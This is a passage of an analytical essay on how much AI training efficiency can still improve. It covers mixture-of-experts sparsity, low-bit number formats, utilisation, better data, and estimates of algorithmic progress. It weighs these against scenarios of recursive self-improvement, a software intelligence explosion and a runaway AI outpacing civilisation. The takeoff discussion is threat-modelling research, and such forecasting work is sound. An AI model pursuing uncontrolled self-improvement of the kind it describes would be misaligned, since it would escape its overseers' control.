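DeepSeek-V3, famous for its low training cost, took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours to train in full, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, contrasts this with the 30.84 million H100 chip-hours, 11 times as many, that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from the same year. In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed other open models. Josephson attributes the savings to MoE, lower-precision training, and a compressed form of attention.

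The difference in the number of operations explains almost the whole gap in chip-hours. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion weights on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta used 405 billion weights on each of about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 11.5 times as many. Dividing by the chip-hours gives the same speed for both companies, roughly 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second on each chip. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which should have been up to twice as fast as Meta's 16-bit ones, but the overheads of running a sparse model on chips with slower links probably cancelled that advantage.

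The comparison doesn't show that sparsity alone cuts training hours 11-fold at equal quality, because the two companies used different training text and DeepSeek also trained its model to predict an extra token ahead, which it found improved the results. In the last stage, DeepSeek trained V3 on answers from R1, another of its models. The 2.788 million hours also exclude all research and trial runs before the official training run. Llama 3.1 405B is a poor baseline too, because nobody has shown that it took the fewest training hours of any dense model of its quality. If the sevenfold estimate is right, DeepSeek-V3 should match a dense model with 260 billion weights, so better data and training methods would have to account for the rest of its lead over one with 405 billion.

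### Sparse attention

MoE doesn't reduce the compute used for attention, which grows with the square of the text's length and so makes up most of the total for long texts. In sparse attention, the model first uses a small computation to pick out the earlier tokens that are likely to matter, then runs the full comparison only on those.

DeepSeek's next generation combines this with compression. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge the cached results for several neighbouring tokens into one entry and then select the most relevant entries. Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and compare the new token with all the entries. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs an estimated 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it uses 49 billion weights per token, up from 37 billion. A smaller version,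 which uses 13 billion weights per token, needs 10% of V3.2's arithmetic and 7% of its cache.

Sparse attention therefore saves arithmetic, and it also saves memory if the model compresses its cache. These savings are large only for very long texts. In a conversation of a thousand tokens, attention is a small part of the computation, so removing most of it would hardly change the total. The savings matter for AI agents that do research or write software, whose working records can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

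### Number formats

A computer stores a number such as 0.011 in a form like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few give the exponent, which sets the size, and the rest give the fraction, which sets the accuracy. Using fewer bits saves memory, reduces the data to be moved and, if the chip supports the format, speeds up multiplication. Halving the bits has usually doubled a chip's peak speed.

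| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Memory for 671 billion weights | H100s needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 2,684 GB | 34 |
| BF16 | 1, 8, 7 | 1,342 GB | 17 |
| FP8 | 1, 4, 3 | 671 GB | 9 |
| NVFP4 | 1, 2, 1, plus shared scales | 377 GB | 5 |

A 4-bit number of this kind can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent other numbers, programs store a shared scaling factor for each group. If the largest number in a group is 0.024, a scaling factor of 0.004 maps it to 6, the top of the range. Another number in the group, 0.011, becomes 2.75, which rounds to 3 and stands for 0.012. But if the group contains a single outlier of 2.4, the scaling factor has to be 0.4, and 0.011 rounds to zero.

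Smaller groups limit the damage from outliers but need more scaling factors. Nvidia's 4-bit NVFP4 format gives every 16 numbers an 8-bit factor, so it takes about 4.5 bits per number. DeepSeek-V3 used 8-bit numbers, in groups of 128 for the intermediate results and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

Rounding errors also build up in sums. When an H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total, and DeepSeek measured errors of nearly 2% in sums of 4,096 products. Its engineers therefore added each partial sum to a 32-bit total after every 128 products. They also kept higher precision for the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding, including the router and attention. They did the same for the master copy of the weights, because rounding would otherwise erase the small adjustments made in training. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed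 within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

### Compressing a finished model

Engineers can round the weights after training or train the model in low precision from the start. Rounding a finished model takes little compute and speeds up inference, because the chip reads less data for each token. In a 4.5-bit format, the 70-billion-weight model on one H100 could generate about 85 tokens a second for a single user instead of 48.

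How much rounding harms a model depends on how it was trained. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 small models and then rounded their weights. The extra loss grew exponentially as they removed bits. It also grew with the amount of training text per weight, perhaps because a model that has learned more stores more information in each weight. Past a certain point, more training made the rounded model worse. This is a problem because companies train models on far more text than would be most efficient for training alone, to get small models that are cheap to run.

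Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts. Rounding only the weights doesn't speed up training, because the chip still multiplies in the higher precision. DeepSeek used the method in the later stages of training DeepSeek-V4, whose experts have 4-bit weights. DeepSeek's chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than two 8-bit numbers, so for now the 4-bit weights save only memory. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could make 4-bit by 8-bit multiplication a third more efficient.

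### A scaling law for precision

Training itself becomes cheaper only when the weights and the intermediate results both have fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues modelled the cost in quality by treating a low-precision model as a smaller one:

loss = A ÷ N_eff^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits. N_eff is the effective number of weights, and γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments, and E is the loss that training cannot remove. The bracket is cubed because rounding the weights, the intermediate results and the attention cache each shrinks the effective size by a similar factor.

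If training cost is proportional to N × D × P, halving the bits pays for twice as many weights, but each weight is worth less. Kumar and colleagues found the best trade at 7 to 8 bits. They also calculated that training below 4 bits would need a model more than four times as large to reach the same loss. A γ of about 4 reproduces both results, and gives these values for a fixed budget and a fixed amount of text:

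| Bits | Effective share of each weight | Effective weights for the same budget (16 bits = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

Training in 8 bits instead of 16 is twice as fast, but the gain is equivalent to only 37% more effective weights. Going down to 4 bits loses most of that gain, and going to 2 bits does real harm. By these figures, the industry had almost nothing left to gain from lowering precision once it reached 8 bits.

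That conclusion was too pessimistic. The largest model in the study had 1.7 billion weights, and Kumar and colleagues kept the model design fixed, noting that changing it can recover much of the lost quality. A better rounding method gives a higher effective share at the same number of bits. *QuEST* (2025) fitted a similar law with an improved training method and found that about 4 bits worked best, slightly better than 3 and clearly better than higher precisions. The method also trained models stably with 1-bit weights and intermediate results, although these models were a worse use of the budget. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which studies quantisation-aware training with very few bits, also models precision as a change in effective size that levels off as bits are added. So researchers have roughly halved the optimal number of bits since 2024, while the general shape of the law has held.

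### Training in four bits

Nvidia ran the largest detailed test so far, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). The company trained a model with 12 billion weights in its 4-bit format and compared it with an 8-bit version. It used 10 trillion tokens, nearly 400 times as much text as Kumar and colleagues used in their longest runs. The 4-bit model's loss stayed close to the 8-bit model's, with a small gap opening late in training, and the two had similar accuracy on test tasks. This shows that 4-bit training works in runs of a realistic length. Nvidia sells the chips that run this format, so it has an interest in the result, but other groups have since adopted the method.

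The speedup in practice can be much smaller than the chips' peak speeds suggest. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that a small model trained about 20% faster with Nvidia's recipe than with 16-bit numbers, although the peak 4-bit speed of Nvidia's current chips is at least four times their peak 16-bit speed. By Amdahl's law, we would expect a 20% gain if only about a fifth of the training time had gone into the multiplications that became faster. The recipe used 4-bit numbers only for certain matrix multiplications, and kept the weights, their master copy and the running averages that guide each adjustment at 16 or 32 bits. A larger model spends more of its time on big multiplications and should gain more.

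The Dory team also stopped using 4-bit numbers after 4.5 trillion tokens and planned to use 16-bit numbers from there to 6 trillion. That fits the gap that appeared late in Nvidia's experiment. Near the end of training, the adjustments become very small, and rounding errors can obscure them. Researchers are still working out which parts of the recipe matter. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several versions, but only on medium-sized models.

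### How many halvings are left

Quantisation has a firmer limit than sparsity. A weight stored separately needs at least one bit, so 16-bit precision can be halved only four times, for a maximum saving of 16-fold. Lower precision also reduces quality, so the useful range for training seems to end around 4 bits, two halvings below the 16-bit standard of a few years ago.

DeepSeek, which publishes more about its methods than most leading developers, had used one of these halvings by 2024, when it trained DeepSeek-V3 mostly in 8 bits. By 2026 it had used both for the stored weights of its models' experts. Moving the rest of the training arithmetic from 8 bits to 4 could at best double its speed, and the experience with Dory suggests that the real gain may be much smaller. Going below 4 bits would require rounding methods that make 2-bit training worthwhile, and new chips, since Nvidia's have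 no floating-point format smaller than 4 bits.

Sparsity has more room to increase. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses one weight in 33 for each token, against one in 18 for DeepSeek-V3, and in the experiments at Ant Group and Amazon the loss was still falling at the sparsest settings tested. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), which draws on 446 experiments at the Chinese company Tencent, found that the best share of active weights falls as models grow. But each increase in sparsity saves less than the one before. At Ant Group, using one weight in 20 cut arithmetic sevenfold. Further increases also require more memory and faster links between chips, which software alone cannot supply.

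## What do these savings add up to, and what lies beyond them?

Multiplying the separate limits gives the bounded-speedup view a number. Take a company that trains a dense model with 8-bit numbers and reaches 40% of its chips' peak speed. Perfect utilisation would make its training 2.5 times faster, and 4-bit arithmetic could at best double the speed again. For sparsity, five is a reasonable middle value. Ant Group measured a sevenfold saving in operations, and perhaps a fourfold saving in time would remain after the slowdown that Amazon's researchers found in very sparse models. Together:

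2.5 × 2 × 5 = 25

A 25-fold saving is 1.4 orders of magnitude. The company could train an equally good model with one twenty-fifth of the chip-hours, or put the saving toward a larger run. Each new numbered GPT model has taken roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, so a 25-fold saving is less than the increase from one model to the next.

### How much the 25 can vary

The result depends heavily on where the company starts.

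| Starting point | Utilisation | Precision | Sparsity | Total | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1.4 |
| Dense model, 16-bit numbers, 21% utilisation | 4.8 | 4 | 7 | 134 | 2.1 |
| Company like DeepSeek, at every limit | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.2 |
| Company like DeepSeek, after good engineering | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

The inefficient company in the second row could gain slightly more than the hundredfold the LessWrong commenter estimated. But leading developers no longer train dense models in 16 bits. DeepSeek-V3 was already sparse and used mostly 8-bit numbers, so the last two rows include only a small further gain from sparsity (the 1.5 and 1.2 are guesses). The last row also assumes that 4-bit training brings the 20% speedup seen with Dory and that utilisation rises by half.

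The factors also affect one another. DeepSeek-V3 reached only about 20% of the hardware's 8-bit peak, so its utilisation factor is 5 instead of 2.5, and most of the saving from 8-bit numbers was still unrealised because hardware sat idle. Sparsity also lowers utilisation. If a very sparse model takes 1.7 times as long per operation, as in Amazon's calculations, and the slowdown can't be engineered away, the factor of 25 falls to about 15.

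*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, offers similar numbers, though they are guesses: this kind of engineering gains perhaps 20-fold over a hasty first version, and threefold once the easy fixes have been made. It also explains why such work rarely shows up as progress. Suppose a company runs at 60% utilisation, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the larger network is harder to manage, and works its way back to 60%. Its engineers have achieved a 1.5-fold speedup, but utilisation is only back where it started. Anyone who counts that speedup as algorithmic progress and also counts the new chips has counted the same gain twice. The post suggests that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, may have done some of this when he guessed in 2025 that algorithms improve about fourfold a year.

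### Twenty-five-fold, in years

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 25-fold gain takes 2.9 years. Effective compute grows faster, because companies also buy more and better chips. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from chip technology, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the product down from about 11 to 10. At that rate, a 25-fold gain takes 1.4 years.

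Newer figures shorten the time further. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho estimated software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50.

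| What grows | Factor per year | Time to grow 25-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency, low end of Ho's range | 2 | 4.6 years |
| Software efficiency, usual estimate | 3 | 2.9 years |
| Software efficiency, Ho's best guess | 10 | 1.4 years |
| Effective compute, Genewein and colleagues | 10 | 1.4 years |
| Effective compute, 5 × 3 | 15 | 1.2 years |
| Effective compute, 5 × 10 | 50 | 10 months |

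An AI system that found the whole 25-fold saving in a month would therefore put its owner ten months to three years ahead on most of these estimates. That lead could matter a lot in a race between companies. But the gain would come only once, and progress would then return to its earlier rate unless something else had changed.

The fivefold growth in training runs may not last, either. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and training runs cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever.

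### How well does anyone know the rate?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models an AI company whose AI systems do part of its research. The rate of efficiency progress matters more than any other input to the model. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, but published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

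The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an Epoch AI study of 231 models. The study fitted a formula relating a model's error to its size, training text and date, and credited software with the improvement that size and text did not explain. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. With later data, the 95% interval for the yearly reduction runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. Ho, who worked on the study, concedes that this is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

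A simpler method is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* does this for many levels, and the rate in its title is a weighted average of the results. Such lines are often based on only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain every month, or 244 million-fold a year.

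"Catch-up" is an important qualification because it refers to how fast it becomes cheaper to do what some larger model could already do. One way to catch up with little computation is distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the computation to train. Distillation lowers the price of existing abilities but doesn't produce a better model than the one it copies. According to the post on the nature of algorithmic progress, distillation probably explains most of the fall in the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about threefold to algorithms after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

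RSI depends on making the best models better, and software has contributed much less to that. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the scores of 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They separated the effects of training computation, improvements shared across the field, the advantages of particular companies and the quirks of single models. The shared improvements were equivalent to multiplying training computation by 7.5 over the period, or by between three and four a year. The computation used to train the top-scoring model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the same period, and this alone could account for the whole rise in the top score.

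The factor of 5,000 looks too high. It compares Meta's Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4's, took about 5 × 10²⁶, only 600 times as many. A factor of 600 is still far larger than 7.5. Software mattered more for small models. Among the major developers, the computation needed for a low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold, as they used better training methods instead of larger models.

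### Which inventions produced the gains

If software improved tenfold a year, GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, would differ in efficiency by a factor of nearly a million. Their designs are not different enough to make this plausible. Ho raises this problem with his own estimate, and thinks the likely explanations are better data and inventions that help more in larger training runs.

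Gundlach and colleagues tested for such inventions directly. They started from an estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small Transformers and removed one modern improvement at a time, such as a better optimiser or a better way of encoding word order. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements and the switch to the Transformer from the kind of network before it saved a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, so algorithmic improvements overlap, just as hardware savings do.

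Next they compared how the designs improve as training runs grow. The older network, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forwards, while a Transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at once. In both, the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of the computation C:

LSTM: loss − E = a ÷ C^p

Transformer: loss − E = b ÷ C^q

Here E is the rest of the loss, and a, b, p and q are constants. If q equals p, the Transformer saves the same multiple at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that q is larger, so the saving grows in proportion to C^(q/p − 1). At the training budgets of 2017, the saving was about 77-fold. The savings from optimisers and the other small improvements showed no such growth.

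Their reconstruction for 2023 budgets accounts for a 3,360-fold gain out of the 22,000:

- 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to Transformers.
- 3.7-fold from correcting a mistake about size. Developers had followed a rule that made models too large for the amount of text they trained on, until a 2022 DeepMind study found that the two should grow together.
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts designs.

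On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the correction make up 88% of the gain. With a tiny compute budget of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the decade was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware under Moore's law.

Measured algorithmic efficiency can rise even when nobody is inventing new algorithms. Suppose a company adopted the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing afterwards except to use more computation every year. Its algorithms would seem to improve every year when compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that as computing budgets grow, the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts Transformer relative to an LSTM rises 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

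The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest Transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and the figure of 352 comes from extending the fitted curves by several orders of magnitude. A somewhat different exponent for the LSTM would change it a lot. Few researchers have published attempts to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might also narrow the gap. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat it as settled that past progress favoured large runs, and consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training computation to exploit them. Automating research could then greatly improve algorithms without a comparable gain in capability until computing hardware caught up.

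Josephson similarly distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which do little or even harm until a model is large. Multi-query attention, which shrinks the attention cache, is compute-dependent. It seemed unimportant in 2019, when researchers tried it on small models that had memory to spare. With colleagues at the University of Chicago, Josephson added three compute-independent improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights, which together saved a factor of 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, leaves the result of the computation unchanged, so part of that saving is presumably better utilisation, which the 25 already includes. Compute-dependent advances such as the Transformer saved 10- to 50-fold or more, and Josephson guesses that they make up about 99% of the historical gain.

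Tom Davidson, a researcher on takeoff speeds, objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal what an academic group would miss. Both points seem right, and they weaken the case for a hard barrier, because a company with plenty of chips can find these advances without a frontier run for each one.

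Because the Transformer's advantage depends on scale, it stops growing when the stock of chips is fixed, so a software intelligence explosion could not repeat that part of past progress. But if a new design needed scale, the scale would already be available. The largest known training run is almost 40,000 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used. An AI system that discovered something as important as the Transformer today could benefit from it in the next training run. It is unclear whether any such design is left to find, and there has been one clear example in more than a decade.

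Apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, the post on the nature of algorithmic progress credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. From this it infers that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach allows. The post still predicts a fast takeoff. It argues that a different kind of AI will eventually replace language models, and that if researchers quickly get close to the limit of each approach, they will do the same with that one.

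### Better data

None of the three factors in the 25 involves training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement came from changes in that data. Meta's Llama 2 probably knows more than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 or the varieties of internet spam, because its makers filtered their text less, but nobody tests for such knowledge. Newer training sets concentrate on the abilities that people want, and developers pay for this. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

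In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, measured how much compute was saved by better training text and by better model designs. They trained small models on combinations of representative open designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Because the training text differed, they could not compare the models by loss, so they used ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design reduced it 3.7-fold.

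Those two factors multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years. The two kinds of improvement evidently overlap a good deal in the computation they save, although Patel and Han describe them as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts 88% of the variation in test scores. At 1.57-fold a year, the one-off 25-fold saving would be worth seven years of progress instead of three.

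There are good reasons to think 1.57 is too low for a frontier company. The runs were tiny, which hides any advantage that appears only at scale, and the study left out synthetic data, expert-written data and everything after the first stage of training. Patel and Han add that much research on model design kept large runs from breaking down, and so made more computation usable, but was never meant to save operations. But there are also reasons to expect the gains from filtering to shrink. Most of the text collections they compared are selections from the same crawl of the web, and a large model has room for mediocre text that would crowd out better text in a small one.

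For RSI, the kind of work that produces these improvements matters as well as how much they yield. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Patel and Han that an automated researcher could find many of them by trial and error. It could filter the text one way, train a small model, test it, and try again. This doesn't require understanding the network's weights, which was the obstacle for the seed AI.

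Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small and much-copied project, shows how the categories combine. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73 of computing, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. The post on the nature of algorithmic progress estimates that this 600-fold fall in cost came from a sixfold gain from cheaper hardware, fivefold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and eightfold from better data. The last three together account for a 100-fold reduction, and the kind of engineering that raises utilisation contributed the least.

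### Reinforcement learning and time to think

Most efficiency estimates leave out reasoning models, the most important improvement after 2024. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They learn to do this well through reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, such as programming problems with tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some benchmarks. An earlier Epoch analysis found that they improved performance on hard science and mathematics questions about as much as a tenfold increase in training computation would.

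Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. This kind of gain can't be counted in the 25-fold calculation, because a reasoning model does more arithmetic per answer rather than less.

Its cost is a different kind of limit. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens a model writes, so each equal gain takes several times as much computation as the last. Here the bounded and unbounded savings complement each other. If tokens became 25 times cheaper, a model could write 25 times as many for the same money, which would raise its score about 1.4 times as much as a tenfold increase would.

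Better environments may have more room for growth, since AI systems can write tasks and checks themselves. Ho wonders whether better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, but says he does not know how far that could go. The argument that software gains come only from larger training runs is weaker here, because models improved between early 2025 and early 2026 without much growth in training computation.

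More copies of an AI, or cheaper ones, also can't substitute for a more capable one. Tadepalli notes that the usual economic models of research treat workers as interchangeable units of productivity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do eventually limit progress. A 25-fold saving has the most effect on RSI when better data and training also widen the range of research that AI can do.

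### Twelve orders of magnitude?

How much room software has left depends on the least computation that could produce a given level of intelligence, which nobody knows. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the human brain as a reference point. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, labels it a rough note, and the calculation has three steps:

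1. A human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while it learns, from birth to adulthood. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 will take 10²⁹ to train. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, AI training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.
2. Human learning is itself far from ideal. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their lessons could be better, and evolution designed their brains by blind search under biological constraints. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this.
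3. The sum is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

A factor of 10¹² is 40 billion times 25. If software improved tenfold every year, it would take 12 years to use up that factor. At threefold a year, it would take about 25 years.

The estimate of 10²⁹ for GPT-6 is already doubtful. OpenAI released a GPT-6 model in 2026 without disclosing its training computation, but the largest run Epoch AI lists used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 200 times fewer. Starting from that figure would reduce step one from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, provided the resulting model were as capable as an educated adult. The estimate for the brain is at least as uncertain. If a lifetime of learning is equivalent to 10²⁶ operations on a chip, which some people consider possible, hardly any gap remains in step one. Neither brain estimate accounts for evolution, which gave the newborn brain a structure that a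 network with random weights lacks.

Step two accounts for most of the total but has the least support. It spans a millionfold range and is based on a list of reasons why the brain could be better, not on an actual better design. It also multiplies the gains from separate improvements, although in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues the combined gain was barely a third of the product of the individual gains.

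However, the bounded-speedup view would be wrong even if this estimate were much too high. If the true figure were three orders of magnitude rather than twelve, software could still improve a thousandfold, which is 40 times the combined saving from utilisation, precision and sparsity.

### Does complexity theory set a limit?

A more abstract argument for diminishing returns comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Some of its limits hold for every possible program, including any that an AI could write. For example, sorting a list of n entries by comparing them requires at least about n × log n comparisons in general.

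A computer scientist writing for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, applied this way of thinking to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. In chess, additional computing power brings smaller and smaller returns. Suppose that designing intelligent machines is similar, and that a machine of intelligence I improves its successors at a rate proportional to the logarithm of I:

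dI/dt = k × log I

If the rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, a machine with an intelligence of a million would progress only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. After a time T, intelligence would have grown roughly as T × log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. If the rate is instead proportional to intelligence itself, growth would be exponential. The Princeton writer does not claim to know which is true but finds the first, chess-like case very plausible, which is enough to cast doubt on Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

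The argument has a gap as a forecast because intelligence has no natural unit. What the machine can do is what matters in the end, but whether its improvement counts as linear or exponential depends on the scale someone chooses. For example, a steady rise in chess rating corresponds to an exponential rise in the computing power an older program would need to play equally well.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* rejects the argument more broadly. Complexity theory describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but it puts few limits on constant factors, so a program could become a thousand times faster without violating any theorem. An AI can also obtain more computers. A small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate return, as when a slightly stronger player wins most of the games in a long match. Many of the theorems concern exact solutions to the worst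 case of a problem, which AI systems rarely need. Complexity theory may well prevent intelligence from growing without limit, but it gives no reason to place the limit near the human level, or near 25 times today's efficiency.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes on LessWrong, argues from physics and biology that a limit is near. His *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* responds to Yudkowsky's claim that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows and that its software is less than 1% efficient.

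Cannell begins with energy, estimating that the brain performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A millionfold improvement in efficiency would leave about one electronvolt per operation. Each operation has to read a stored value, multiply it and write the result, and Cannell calculates that one electronvolt is too little to do this reliably on any computer that erases information as it works. A reversible computer, which does not erase information, could in theory use less, but it would be larger, slower or otherwise impractical. So the brain may be close to the practical limit of energy efficiency while still far from the theoretical one.

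This doesn't settle how much software can improve, since a very efficient processor can still run a wasteful program. Cannell argues that evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years and found similar circuits for intelligence in several separate lineages, and that human researchers then arrived at much the same design, large neural networks. He concludes that a design many orders of magnitude better must be rare and hard to find, and that every year of smooth progress makes it less likely that one exists. He compares this with video games. No engineer could run a modern game engine on an Atari 2600, and programmers took only a few years to get close to the best that each new generation of hardware could do.

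Cannell argues that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go in about a day, is not a counterexample, because it used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. He adds that Go is a tiny world that leaves most of a human brain's capacity unused. Language models similarly learn from orders of magnitude more text than any person reads. He takes this as evidence that AI has no secret advantage over the brain. But it also shows that the brain learns much more from each sentence than present training methods do, and nobody has yet copied how it does so.

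Commenters pointed out to Cannell that Einstein's brain used no more energy than an average one, and asked why software couldn't go further in the same direction. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that none of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived was ten times as capable as John von Neumann. But human brains share one basic design and size, so the best of them show only how far that design can go.

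Another commenter objected that if brains are near the limit, humans should not have surpassed chimpanzees by so much. Cannell argues that human brains are ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer, and that language then let people accumulate knowledge across generations. He thinks this could happen only once. But AI systems can copy everything one of them has learned into another, which people cannot do, so language may not have been the last transition of this kind.

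Cannell thought a takeoff within days unlikely partly because the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which would need about a day to perform 10²⁶ operations. That reason is now dated. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two days. But the civilisation that a runaway AI would have to outpace has also become more capable since, as Cannell foresaw.

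Cannell's own estimates leave some room for improvement. He puts the training of a human brain at the equivalent of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations on a chip, 5 to 500 times less than the largest known training run. One commenter who accepted much of his reasoning expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude before new hardware became necessary. The commenter thought that about two of those orders of magnitude, a hundredfold gain, could arrive within 6 to 12 months once AI systems did much of the research, and considered that "plenty enough to be scary", though it is far less than Yudkowsky had in mind.

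## What efficiency gains have AI systems found so far?

The savings that make up the factor of 25 come from keeping chips busier, using arithmetic that takes less compute, and making models sparser. If the bounded-speedup view is right, AI systems that search for improvements should find mostly savings like these, and few better training methods or new algorithms. The most detailed evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

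### How AlphaEvolve searches

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes a function that runs any version and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a few earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, along with their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, usually as a block of code to find and a block to replace it.
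3. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it.
4. The new program goes into the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

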